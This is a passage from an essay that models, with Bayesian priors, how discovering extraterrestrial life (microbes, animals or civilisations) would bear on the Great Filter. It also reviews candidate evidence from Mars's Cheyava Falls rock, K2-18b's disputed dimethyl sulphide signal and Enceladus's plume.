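| None | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| r and s | 0.0039 | 1 × 10^-13 |
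| s and q | 0.0035 | 9 × 10^-14 |
| r and q | 0.0035 | 0.50 |
| All three | 1.9 × 10^-10 | 2.3 × 10^-8 |

If r and s are equal, finding extraterrestrial life suggests that both life and intelligence arise easily. No past step can then explain the silence, so q must be tiny. It is just as bad if s and q are equal, because after such a find their product must be 10⁻²², which makes each of them 10⁻¹¹.

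Only a link between r and q helps. With that link, a find suggests that both are sizeable, which leaves s alone to explain the silence. The step still ahead of us therefore has to be linked to the particular past step we learn about from the discovery, not just to past steps in general.

The link doesn't have to be as strong as equality. With independent log-uniform priors, finding extraterrestrial life lowers expected q by 18 per cent. Leaving the silence aside, a looser link would cancel this drop if learning that life starts easily made every sizeable value of q about 22 per cent more probable. With a lower limit of 10^-30, a find halves expected q, so the link would have to make those values about twice as probable.

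The link between r and q is probably weak. The idea of fertile and sterile universes is most persuasive to someone who knows nothing about their own universe, but we already know that ours has long-lived stars, rich chemistry and at least one intelligent species. Our remaining uncertainty about r is mostly about chemical pathways, while for q it is about whether technological societies survive and can travel between the stars. Evidence that life starts in any warm pond would give us little reason to think starships are easier to build. For someone with very wide priors, though, even a weak link might be enough.

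Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, looks for physical causes of such links in his blog post *The Drake equation and correlations*. He considers life spreading between stars, bursts of radiation that sterilise whole regions, zones of a galaxy that suit life, and waves of colonisation, and finds that none would produce massive correlations. If astronomers observed a strong correlation, he would guess that a spacefaring civilisation had caused it, for example by seeding planets with life or wiping out its competitors.

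Most of these mechanisms make some places or periods richer in life than others. That affects how far away our neighbours are likely to be, but it doesn't by itself make the formula wrong. The chance s already applies only to planets with simple life, and q only to civilisations that exist, so their product allows for such clustering. For the argument to reverse, our beliefs about the averages must be linked, so that discovering a high r would give us reason to expect a high q.

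The "Gaian bottleneck" hypothesis gives a better reason to link r and s. As Wilman and colleagues describe it, a young planet soon stops being habitable unless life appears quickly and begins to regulate the climate. Life that does so can keep evolving for billions of years. Evidence that this happens often would raise our estimates of both r and s, and so lower our estimate of q. Fossils on a dead Mars would support a lower estimate of s, because they would suggest that life began there but couldn't keep the planet habitable.

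Genetics could also make s lower when r is higher. In his online guide to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg imagines that evolution can produce two kinds of genetic system: a flexible one like ours, and an inflexible one that never leads to intelligence. Suppose we have a fixed estimate of how often the flexible kind arises. A higher r would then mean only more of the inflexible kind, and s would be proportionally lower. The product r × s would stay the same, so finding a microbe would not change expected q.

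Cosmic hazards might link s to q, since an explosion that sets back evolution on one planet could destroy a civilisation on another, but this link also looks weak. Wilman and colleagues estimate that nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (brief, extremely powerful jets of radiation) together cause a catastrophe on Earth about once every billion years. A civilisation might fill the galaxy within twenty million years, so most would have time to spread before the next disaster.

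### An empty sky may need no special explanation

The trade-off between past and future steps also assumes that the silence is surprising and needs an explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think it seems surprising only because people multiply their best guesses together as if they were certain of them.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which a civilisation arises only if nine conditions are met. The chance of meeting each condition is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying nine of these gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in the galaxy. The chance of finding none would then be 3.7 × 10^-44. But if we repeatedly draw all nine chances at random from that range, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases, because a few low values are enough to make the product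 tiny. The average is still 100 civilisations, because some draws produce far more.

The blog post *SSC Journal Club* illustrates the point with a coin flip. Suppose God made ten billion alien civilisations if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be a paradox, because it would mean the coin had landed tails.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then apply the method to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that pass each later stage and by the average lifetime of a civilisation. When they draw each factor at random from published estimates, they get a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With their own, wider ranges, the chances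 are 52 and 38 per cent.

Most of this result comes from one factor, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the paper finds a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the universe. The range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and someone who thinks it too wide can reasonably reject the result.

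For those who accept it, the silence by itself is hardly a warning, because it mainly lowers their estimate of how common life is.

### How a second origin would bring the puzzle back

Discovering life with an independent origin would remove the uncertainty about how often life begins, which made the empty sky unsurprising. If we keep the ranges in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" for the other factors but assume that life begins on practically every suitable planet, the median number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy rises from 0.32 to about 3,000. The chance of fewer than one per galaxy falls from 52 to about 10 per cent, and an empty observable universe is no longer possible under these assumptions.

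The same ranges would imply that about 30 million civilisations had arisen in our galaxy over ten billion years, and at least a thousand. If none of them filled the galaxy, the chance of a given civilisation doing so would probably be below one in 30 million. The silence, though unchanged, would become strong evidence for a late filter.

Finding a microbe might not justify that assumption, however. In their main calculation, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord count only life capable of evolving much further when they estimate the fraction of planets with life. For simplicity, they then let the chance of intelligence vary by only three powers of ten. A microbe with a dead-end genetic system would show that life is common, but not that this more capable kind is. Much of the uncertainty would then move from r to s, and seeing no signs of other civilizations could still be unsurprising.

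### Have astronomers looked hard enough?

Radio astronomers have good grounds for saying that the search has barely begun. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018) describes the range of possible radio signals as a space with eight dimensions, which include a signal's distance and polarisation. If that space were the size of Earth's oceans, all the searches up to then would have covered about 8,000 litres, between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) cautions that this measure counts every part of the space equally, however likely it is to contain a signal, so searchers may have covered a much larger share of the probability than of the volume.

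Radio searches are not the main evidence for the silence, though. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord calculated how much different observations should raise their 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy:

| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars studied | 53% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% |
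| No civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% |

The survey of galaxies for waste heat found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. This result raises the figure only modestly, because the calculation assumes even odds that such a civilisation is possible and a one-in-a-hundred chance that any given civilisation would become one. The absence of settlers is by far the strongest evidence.

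But we can't be sure that there are no settlers. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) recalls an objection that Robert Freitas made in 1985. We haven't found alien probes in our solar system, but to infer anything from this, we must assume that aliens would have sent them, that the probes would still be here, and that we would have noticed them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues similarly, on a larger scale, that the silence suggests loud, galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but that machines could still be spreading quietly.

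Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's reply depends on what kind of mistake we might be making. If each civilisation has its own chance of escaping our notice, the mistakes matter little, because with many civilisations we would hardly miss them all. It is different if we would miss every one of them for the same reason, perhaps because we misunderstand what advanced technology looks like. If p is the chance of that, the probability of seeing nothing becomes

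p + (1 − p) × e^(−Nrsq).

However crowded the universe is, this never falls below p. Adding even a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake to the earlier calculations has drastic effects on some of them. (Here q has to mean the chance of expanding on a scale that we would expect to notice, whether or not we do.)

With the independent log-uniform prior, almost nothing changes, and finding life still lowers expected q from 0.0042 to 0.0035. With the uniform prior, finding life no longer halves expected q, which stays at 0.5, because someone with that prior would think it more likely that we have misread the sky than that it is empty. If r and s are equal, finding life still lowers expected q a great deal, but to about 0.00005 rather than 10^-13. If all three are equal, finding life raises expected q from about 0.00005 to 0.5. Life on Mars would then suggest that every step is easy and that the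 sky is full of civilisations we have failed to recognise.

The most extreme figures, both hopeful and bleak, therefore depend on complete confidence that the silence is real. Under the uniform prior and the equal-values prior, even a one-in-a-million chance of a shared mistake would bring expected q after a find close to 0.5.

### Civilisations that travel almost as fast as their light

A civilisation could also be large and conspicuous without our having seen it yet. Suppose one began expanding a billion light years away at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, we would first see it after a billion years, and it would arrive a billion years later. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive only about ten million years after its first light reached us, leaving little time for anyone to see it coming.

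Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, works out what this means for the silence. If expanding civilisations have already filled a fraction h of the universe and move at a fraction v of the speed of light, the chance that we can see at least one is

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

Suppose that expanding civilizations have filled half the universe. If they spread at half the speed of light, the chance that we would see at least one is over 99 per cent. That chance falls to 23 per cent at nine tenths of light speed, and to 2 per cent at 99 per cent of light speed. So even if we see none, they could already have filled half the universe if they spread fast enough.

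Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that expanding civilisations could explain this. Once such civilisations have taken all the available space, nobody like us can arise in it, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared early. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and spread at more than half the speed of light. At that speed, any that were close enough for us to see would probably have arrived already, and we wouldn't be here. The estimate assumes that our current date is a typical time for an expanding civilisation to begin.

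This weakens the claim that there are no visible civilisations anywhere in 10^22 planetary systems, but the filter is still very large. Hanson and colleagues expect each expanding civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At their average of about 100 million stars per galaxy, that is one such civilisation for every 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 stars. If r, s and q have to account for 14 powers of ten instead of 22, a find lowers expected q by 12 per cent instead of 18 under the log-uniform prior.

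The trade-off between past and future steps also remains. In their model, if we expect even one other civilisation like ours ever to have existed in our galaxy, the chance that such a civilisation starts expanding must be below about one in 10,000, which they call depressingly low. They also consider that expanders might change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed from a distance. The model would still apply, provided that we would notice if we were living inside their territory, but we could no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they travel.

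A better search might not settle the matter either. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, combine a log-uniform prior for how often civilisations like ours arise with the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses that put more observers in our situation. They find that even a perfect survey with no detections would change the estimate of how fast civilisations can expand but leave the estimate of q unchanged, because the rate at which civilisations arise is so uncertain that a lower rate can account for the whole result.

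## Whether a find is real and began independently of life on Earth

The calculations so far assume we know that a planet has life that began there. After a real announcement, the traces might still turn out to come from nonbiological chemistry, or the life might be related to ours. If either were true, we would learn little about r, and the bad news would not follow.

### Life could have travelled between Mars and Earth

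Large impacts on Mars throw rock into space, and some of it lands on Earth. ALH84001, the meteorite behind the 1996 claim, is one of several hundred examples. Centauri Dreams' *Life from Elsewhere* notes that such rocks have revived panspermia, the idea that organisms can spread from one world to another. Rocks leave Earth less easily because of its stronger gravity and thicker atmosphere, but the biggest early impacts could have sent some to Mars.

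It is less clear whether anything could survive the trip. One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought it more likely that life had begun separately on Mars and Earth than that bacteria had survived the explosion, the long journey through a freezing vacuum and the crash. Part of that worry may be exaggerated, since magnetic measurements suggest that the inside of the Martian meteorite ALH84001 never got hotter than about 40°C on its way to Earth.

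The choice between transfer and a second origin also depends on r, the probability of a second origin, which is what we want to learn. If r is 10^-20, even a transfer with a one in a million chance is 10^14 times as likely as a second origin. A reader can therefore favor two origins over one only if they already believe that life starts fairly easily.

As Hanson pointed out, if a rock had carried life from one planet to the other, we would learn little about r from finding it, only that microbes can survive the trip.

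### Life from outside the solar system

Hanson draws a different conclusion if single-celled life is older than the solar system and drifted here from elsewhere. He thinks this "could help" an optimist. Evolution would have had perhaps ten billion extra years to complete difficult steps before Earth existed, so more of the Great Filter could lie in the making of the first cells. He finds the idea plausible because the earliest life we know of was already amazingly complex and has hardly changed since. (The self-indication assumption favours it too.)

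The drawback, as Hanson says, is that life that spreads widely gives the next step many more places to start. Suppose life began only once in the observable universe but then spread to all of the roughly 10^11 suitable planets in our galaxy. None has produced a visible civilisation, so s × q can be no more than about 10^-11, compared with 10^-22 if life begins easily everywhere. Life from outside the solar system would therefore leave the later steps with about half of the filter's 22 powers of ten, which is worse news than a local transfer but better than a second origin.

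If microbes on Mars were related to those on Earth, that would not show which route they had taken. Hanson suggests looking for single-celled life inside comets.

### How to recognise a second origin

Biologists would look for features that any life needs but that could have taken a different form. IFLScience's *If we found life on Mars what would that mean* gives the example of handedness. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. The opposite handedness would presumably work just as well, as long as an organism used it consistently.

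Martian microbes with right-handed amino acids would be very hard to explain as relatives of life on Earth, whose proteins are made from left-handed ones. Left-handed amino acids would prove much less, because life with a separate origin would have at least an even chance of using them too. The chance is perhaps better than even, since some meteorites contain a slight excess of left-handed amino acids.

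Another test is the genetic polymer, the long molecule that stores hereditary information. All known cells use DNA, but chemists have built alternatives with different backbones that can also store information. A microbe that used one of these would suggest a separate origin.

Proteins on Earth use a standard set of 20 amino acids, though chemists know of hundreds. If a separate origin picked 20 at random from 100 candidates, its chance of matching our set would be about 1 in 5 × 10^20. The real choice was probably not random. Glycine and alanine form readily without life, so many kinds of life might use them, and sharing those two would be only weak evidence that a find is related to life on Earth. Sharing all 20 would be strong evidence.

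The clearest sign that Martian life shares an ancestor with ours would be the same genetic code, which matches three-letter stretches of DNA to amino acids. Much of the code looks arbitrary, so a match would be nearly conclusive. Biologists could then compare genes to see where the Martian microbe joins our family tree. If its closest relatives were bacteria that live on human skin, a spacecraft probably brought it. If it branched off before all known life diverged, its ancestors probably crossed between the planets in a rock billions of years ago.

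These tests are better at proving a relationship than at ruling one out. If our genetic system replaced an earlier one, a rock could have carried life between the planets before the replacement. The two branches could then look unrelated today despite having a common ancestor.

### What survives in a fossil

Nearly all of these tests need fresh molecules, and the most promising Martian rocks are billions of years old. The oldest DNA sequenced so far is roughly two million years old. Amino acids last longer, but they slowly convert between left- and right-handed forms until the mixture contains equal amounts of both. The carbon skeletons of fats can survive for more than a billion years. Minerals, rock textures and isotope ratios can last longer still, but organisms with completely different genetics could leave the same traces.

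The cold on Mars slows this decay, but radiation breaks up molecules near the surface. A Martian fossil might well convince everyone that Mars once had life without showing whether that life was related to ours.

### Farther away, transfer is less likely but the evidence is weaker

Europa, a moon of Jupiter, and Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, have oceans under their ice. Few rocks from Earth or Mars get that far, and any microbes they carried would still have to pass through kilometres of ice. If something lives in those oceans now, a probe could in principle collect it and run every test above. But spacecraft visit these moons far less often than Mars, and none has landed on either.

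We can almost assume that life on a planet around another star began independently of life on Earth, because rocks very rarely pass from one planetary system to another. But the evidence for it would be much weaker than for life in our solar system. Astronomers can't examine a cell or even a rock from such a planet, and have to rely on faint traces of gas in starlight.

Hanson allows that Earth and Mars may have shared some unusual environment. Both planets formed from the same cloud, around the same star. If only one planetary system in 10^20 has a certain rare ingredient, and life starts on practically every suitable world that has it, then we must live in one of those systems, because we exist. Life on Mars could then have begun independently of life on Earth even if r, averaged over the universe, is tiny. Distance helps here too, because life around another star would be much harder to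 explain in this way.

### A Bayes factor for an uncertain find

We can put these doubts into a formula. Take two hypotheses: "easy", on which life starts readily and Mars had its own, and "rare", on which life almost never starts and Earth and Mars had at most one origin between them. The evidence is a report of life on Mars. Three chances matter:

- d, the detection chance, is the chance that scientists report life if Mars had it.
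- t, the transfer chance, is the chance that life reached both planets if it began on only one.
- f, the false-alarm chance, is the chance that scientists report life if Mars never had any.

If life starts easily, the chance of a report is d. If it almost never starts, a report can come about through a transfer that scientists detect, with chance t × d, or through a false alarm on a lifeless Mars, with chance (1 − t) × f. So

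Bayes factor = d / (t × d + (1 − t) × f).

With a detection chance of 0.8, a transfer chance of 0.3 and a false-alarm chance of 0.05, the Bayes factor is 0.8/(0.24 + 0.035), or about 3. Someone who began with even odds that life starts easily would end up 74 per cent sure of it. If the transfer and false-alarm chances were both 0.001, the Bayes factor would be over 400 and the same person would end up 99.8 per cent sure. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the chance of transfer or of a false alarm.

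| Transfer chance | False-alarm chance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 445 |

Reducing only one of the two doubts helps little. Even with no risk of a false alarm, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/t, where t is the chance that life transferred between the planets. If t is 0.3, the limit is 3.3. An unusual environment shared by both planets would limit the Bayes factor in the same way.

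Testing whether the life began independently of ours can remove that limit. If life related to ours would look unrelated only once in 300 times, finding a microbe that looks unrelated cuts the effective chance of transfer from 0.3 to 0.001. Such a test would be possible with a living microbe but probably not with an ancient fossil.

The effect on our own prospects can be even smaller. With independent log-uniform priors down to 10^-100, a report with a Bayes factor of 445 lowers expected q by about 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a find that is certain. A report with a Bayes factor of 2.9 lowers it by only about 0.1 per cent. Under that prior, the chance that Mars had its own life is about 1 in 240, so a transfer or a mistake is still by far the more likely explanation after the weaker report.

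In 2021 a group of NASA scientists proposed the CoLD ("confidence of life detection") scale for judging reports of extraterrestrial life. At level 1 scientists have detected a possible sign of life. At level 2 they have ruled out contamination, at level 3 they have shown that life could produce the sign in that environment, and at level 4 they have ruled out the known non-biological sources. The remaining levels require them to find a separate sign of life, rule out explanations that critics have proposed since the announcement, and make follow-up observations of something that life there should do.

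Moving a claim up this scale lowers f, but none of the seven levels concerns t, so the claim could reach the top level even if the Martian organisms had distant ancestors on Earth.

### The spotted rock on Mars

The strongest current candidate is Cheyava Falls, a rock on Mars that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in July 2024 in an ancient river valley at the edge of Jezero Crater. The rover drilled a core from it, named Sapphire Canyon. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes the rock as a reddish mudstone that contains organic matter, which is made of carbon compounds and can form with or without life.

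The mudstone has two kinds of small marks. Dark specks about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, which the team called "poppy seeds", are rich in iron and phosphorus and are probably the mineral vivianite. Larger "leopard spots", up to a millimetre across, have similar dark rims around paler centres that contain an iron sulphide, probably greigite. The marks don't line up with the layers of mud, so they seem to have formed in place after the mud settled.

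On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals. Some get energy by using organic matter to convert rust-like iron into a more soluble form, which can then combine with phosphate to make vivianite. Others use sulphate and produce sulphide. The spots would fit a community that used up the iron first and then turned to sulphate, which yields less energy. The rover also found the strongest organic signal in the rock with the most of these minerals and the least rusty colour, and no organic signal in the rock with the least of these minerals.

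Hurowitz and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that no life was involved. This hypothesis explains the iron quite well, because many organic compounds can dissolve rust-like minerals at 10 to 80°C without microbes. The organic matter could have come from meteorites or Martian chemistry.

The sulphide is harder to explain without life, because organic matter alone converts sulphate to sulphide extremely slowly below about 150 to 200°C. The rocks show no clear sign of such heat, and they would have had to be buried under more than five kilometres of rock to reach it. Volcanic gases could have supplied sulphide from a distance, but the rover had found no evidence of a source in the areas it had explored.

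Hurowitz and colleagues call the marks a "potential biosignature", meaning they are consistent with life but scientists need more data to decide. That label seems right. The known non-biological explanations are weak, which counts in favour of life, but nobody knows how often lifeless Martian mud produces spots like these, so f is very uncertain. Geologists still disagree about whether life made similar spots in rocks on Earth. The claim has not passed level 4 on the CoLD scale.

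A June 2026 result added hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the most robust evidence of it so far in Jezero Crater (Gohd, 2026, *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*). This strengthens the case that the ingredients for life were there, but the molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only studying samples in laboratories on Earth can settle which (Inyama, 2026, *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*).

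### Bringing Martian samples to Earth

There is currently no mission to bring the Sapphire Canyon core to Earth. NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to fetch Perseverance's samples, but the estimated cost rose to about $11 billion, with arrival in 2040. Another review estimated that the samples could arrive in 2035 at a cost of about $8 billion (David 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). The Trump administration asked to cancel the programme. Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions but did not earmark it for sample return (Smith 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*).

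NASA will resume work in January 2027 with a study of cheaper ways to collect the tubes. According to David, the final report is due in the winter of 2027–28. Even if its findings are favourable, building and flying the mission would take years more.

China may be the first to bring rock back from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 in about 2028 and return roughly 500 grams in 2031. Those samples could reveal life elsewhere on Mars, but they won't include the spotted mudstone. Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover, also due for launch in 2028, will do its analysis on Mars and return no samples.

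Live Science's *World's first round-trip mission to Mars has launched* reports that Japan's MMX mission is on its way to collect material from Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons. Phobos may carry a little dust from impacts on Mars, so its soil could hold some of the same debris that sometimes reaches Earth.

Laboratories on Earth could reduce f a great deal by measuring isotopes in single mineral grains, identifying the organic molecules and repeating each other's work. If the core held only minerals and degraded carbon, however, they would probably learn little about t. With the figures in the table, the Bayes factor would rise from 2.9 to 3.3, and Hanson and Bostrom's bad news would still depend mostly on how likely one thought a transfer had been.

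### The disputed gas on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and nearly nine times as massive. It orbits a red dwarf star about 120 light years away, so any life there almost certainly began independently of life on Earth, but astronomers don't agree that they have detected anything unusual.

In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulphide (DMS), or a related gas, in measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope. On Earth, nearly all DMS comes from ocean life. The data were about 20 times as probable under a model with one or both gases as under a model with neither, a result of about three sigma. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data support the presence of the gases, but it doesn't measure whether life produced them.

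Other teams soon questioned the signal. Brown (2026) summarises several reanalyses in *On Earth, dimethyl sulfide is produced overwhelmingly by life in the oceans*. One group combined the near- and mid-infrared data and found too little evidence for either gas. Another found correlated noise in the mid-infrared data, and 87.5 per cent of its fits did not favour the gases when it grouped wavelengths in its preferred way.

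If a model includes only a few gases, the best of them can also look like a strong match merely because better candidates were left out. Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes*, point to an analysis in which several hydrocarbons, such as propyne, fitted better. In another, adding DMS gave a Bayes factor of only 1.3, and two other gases did about as well.

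Madhusudhan's group has since answered part of the criticism. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same analysis to ten very different planets and searched each for more than 150 trace gases. It found hints of complex molecules in K2-18b and two other temperate planets of similar size, but not in the other seven. A fault in the instrument should have produced similar signals in all ten spectra.

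This is a reason to take the signal more seriously, though three weak hints from one research group are not a firm detection. Binet and colleagues say they need more observations to identify the molecules and to learn whether living or non-living processes made them. If the hints are real, these similar planets might share them because of chemistry common to that kind of planet rather than because of life.

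Even a firm detection of DMS could still be a false alarm for life. Brown notes that scientists have reported DMS in material from a comet and in an interstellar cloud. These findings show that the gas can form without life, but not how much could build up that way on K2-18b.

Astronomers also don't know whether the planet has an ocean. Madhusudhan's group argues that methane and carbon dioxide, along with an apparent shortage of ammonia, fit a world with an ocean under a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. Tsai and colleagues find that a planet with a deep, hydrogen-rich atmosphere can explain the observations without DMS. They also cite earlier modelling in which an ocean world would need about 20 times the biological activity of modern Earth to keep DMS at detectable levels.

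For now, t is close to zero, but f could be almost as large as the chance of getting such a signal from real life. The Bayes factor for life starting easily is therefore probably not far above 1.

### Organic molecules from Enceladus

Enceladus sprays water from its subsurface ocean into space through cracks near its south pole. NASA's Cassini spacecraft flew through this plume several times before its mission ended in 2017, and detected salts, hydrogen, phosphates and various organic molecules.

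In 2025 a team led by Nozair Khawaja of the Free University of Berlin reported further organic molecules in ice grains that Cassini sampled near Enceladus in 2008. The grains had left the moon only minutes earlier, so the molecules probably came from its ocean. This weakens one non-biological explanation, that radiation makes the molecules after the ice reaches the surface or space, as it can in similar ice in the laboratory. But reactions between hot water and rock on the ocean floor could also produce them, and none of them can be made only by life.

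Enceladus might support life, but no one has found signs of it there. Living cells in its ocean could be much better evidence of a second origin than a Martian fossil, because a probe could examine their amino acids and genetic material, and because life is unlikely to have reached Enceladus from Earth. The European Space Agency is studying a mission that would arrive in the 2050s and sample the moon's plume and surface.

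## What microbes, complex life and civilisations would each rule out

Finding past or present life that began separately from life on Earth would be worse news the further that life had evolved. Bostrom thinks bacteria or algae on Mars would be bad news, something like a trilobite would be very bad, and fossils of a vertebrate-like creature would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

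This ranking follows from Hanson's list of stages. A microbe would show that the first reproducing molecules and simple cells are not the main obstacle, but any of complex cells, sex, many-celled life and intelligence could still be. A cell with a nucleus would rule out the step to complex cells, one of the strongest candidates. An animal fossil would leave only the steps between animals and a species that builds telescopes. A fossil like that on Mars would be alarming for a second reason, because the planet lost most of its surface water more than three billion years ago, so its animals would probably have evolved in less than half the time ours took.

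### Splitting the path from microbes to us

Verendel and Häggström treat everything between simple life and a civilisation like ours as one chance, s. To tell a microbe from a trilobite, we have to split s in two. The figures below come from a new calculation that does this and otherwise keeps their method. It uses four independent chances:

- life: a habitable planet develops simple life (r)
- complexity: simple life leads to animals
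- intelligence: animals lead to a civilisation like ours
- future: such a civilisation becomes visible (q)

Each has a log-uniform prior down to 10^-30, and N is 10^22.

As in the three-chance calculation, we can write the chances, in that order, as 10^-a, 10^-b, 10^-c and 10^-d. The silence requires a + b + c + d to be at least about 22.

An animal fossil leaves little except the possibilities where a and b are close to 0, so c and d must supply the 22 powers of ten between them. The sum is the same as the earlier one for microbes, except that the square has sides of 30 instead of 100. Expected q is therefore

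(13.03 − 9.37)/(900 − 242) = 0.0056.

The full calculation, which doesn't round a and b to 0, gives 0.0059.

| Evidence | Expected q | Share of its value before any evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0145 | 100% |
| The silence | 0.0137 | 95% |
| The silence and microbes | 0.0115 | 80% |
| The silence and animals | 0.0059 | 40% |
| The silence and a civilisation like ours | 10^-19 | practically 0 |

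The numbers support Bostrom's ranking. Finding microbes would remove about a sixth of the hope that remains given the silence, finding animals would remove more than half, and finding a civilisation like ours would remove nearly all of it. In that last case, no past step could explain the silence, so q alone would have to account for all 22 powers of ten.

Finding microbes reduces expected q by less here than in the three-chance calculation with the same lower limit, where it halved expected q. The only change is that s now consists of two uncertain steps instead of one, which raises the prior probability that s is below 10^-22 from 27 to 73 per cent. Dividing the path from microbes to us into five such steps would shrink the reduction further. The result therefore depends on how many separate unlikely steps we think evolution needed after the first cells.

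The figure for animals depends just as much on the range of probabilities we allow for intelligence evolving. Bostrom considers the last part of the path to intelligence, from our recent ancestors to *Homo sapiens*, a relatively weak candidate for the filter because it happened quickly. If at least one animal-bearing planet in 10^10 produces a civilisation like ours, a trilobite on Mars would imply that q is below about 10^-12. On that assumption, finding the fossil would be nearly as bad a sign as finding an alien city.

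### Neighbours like us

We would learn little more about q from finding an extinct civilisation than from finding a living one, although an extinct one sounds like a worse omen. Verendel and Häggström give the chance of finding an extinct one as r × s × (1 − q), and a living one as r × s. Since q must be tiny in both cases, 1 − q is practically 1. Ruins might also show us what went wrong, which could be useful.

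The number of planets astronomers had to search matters more. The table assumes that they examined one planet and found a civilisation there. If they had to search many, and about one planet in M has a civilisation like ours, the silence requires q to be no more than about M/N. If one planet in a thousand has such a civilisation, q is at most about 10^-19. If one in 100 billion does, or roughly one per galaxy, the limit is about 10^-11. This agrees with a remark in Hanson's 1998 essay that radio signals from aliens would be bad news, and worse the nearer their source.

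### Advanced civilisations that stay small

Finding a civilisation well ahead of ours might seem like good news, because it would show that others have survived what we still have to face. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this argument about UFOs in Vox. He thought it very unlikely that any were alien probes, but wrote that if they were, it would be "an immensely hopeful sign in Great Filter terms".

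Hanson disagrees in the blog post *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*. He argues that advanced aliens who had not become visible would leave the total filter as large as before. They would only show that most of it lies beyond their level, and therefore ahead of us too. He adds that any aliens in UFOs would probably be here to stop us from expanding, which would make them part of the filter.

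The disagreement is partly about whether success means reaching the aliens' level or becoming visible. We can split q into the chance that a civilisation like ours reaches that level and the chance that a civilisation at that level becomes visible. If both have the same log-uniform prior as the other chances, the expected chance of reaching the aliens' level is about 0.014 given the silence alone. Finding one such civilisation raises this to about 0.5 and lowers the expected chance of then becoming visible to almost zero.

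Matthews is therefore right if we mainly want to survive and flourish and the aliens leave us alone, but Hanson is right if we want our descendants to fill the galaxy.

Hanson can imagine only two kinds of good news about the future filter. One is a detailed engineering and social analysis showing that we are very close to an irreversible expansion. The other is concrete evidence of a huge, visible civilisation whose signs astronomers might have misread.

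The four-chance calculation agrees with him about the second. If astronomers found exactly one visible civilisation among the 10^22 planets, expected q would rise to about 0.056, nearly four times its value before any evidence. The four exponents would then have to add up to roughly 22, when previously they could add up to as much as 120, so a small exponent for q would become much more likely. (Such a civilisation might still reach the best places before we did.)

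### What could still stop a planet of microbes

Microbes are the likeliest find, so what a discovery would imply depends largely on whether a good candidate for the filter lies between them and us. The physicist Brandon Carter calls this possibility "hypothesis A-minus" in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Under this hypothesis, primitive life starts easily but at least one later step is unlikely, so intelligent life is very rare even where conditions are good. If we found microbes, anyone hopeful about our future would need something like this to be true.

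Bostrom's first test for a Great Filter candidate is that the step happened only once on Earth. Complex cells pass, as far as anyone knows. He also lists many-celled life as a strong candidate, but it now looks like a weak one. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that many-celled life arose independently more than 40 times. Animals might still be a special case, because their cells, unlike those of plants and fungi, can swallow other cells.

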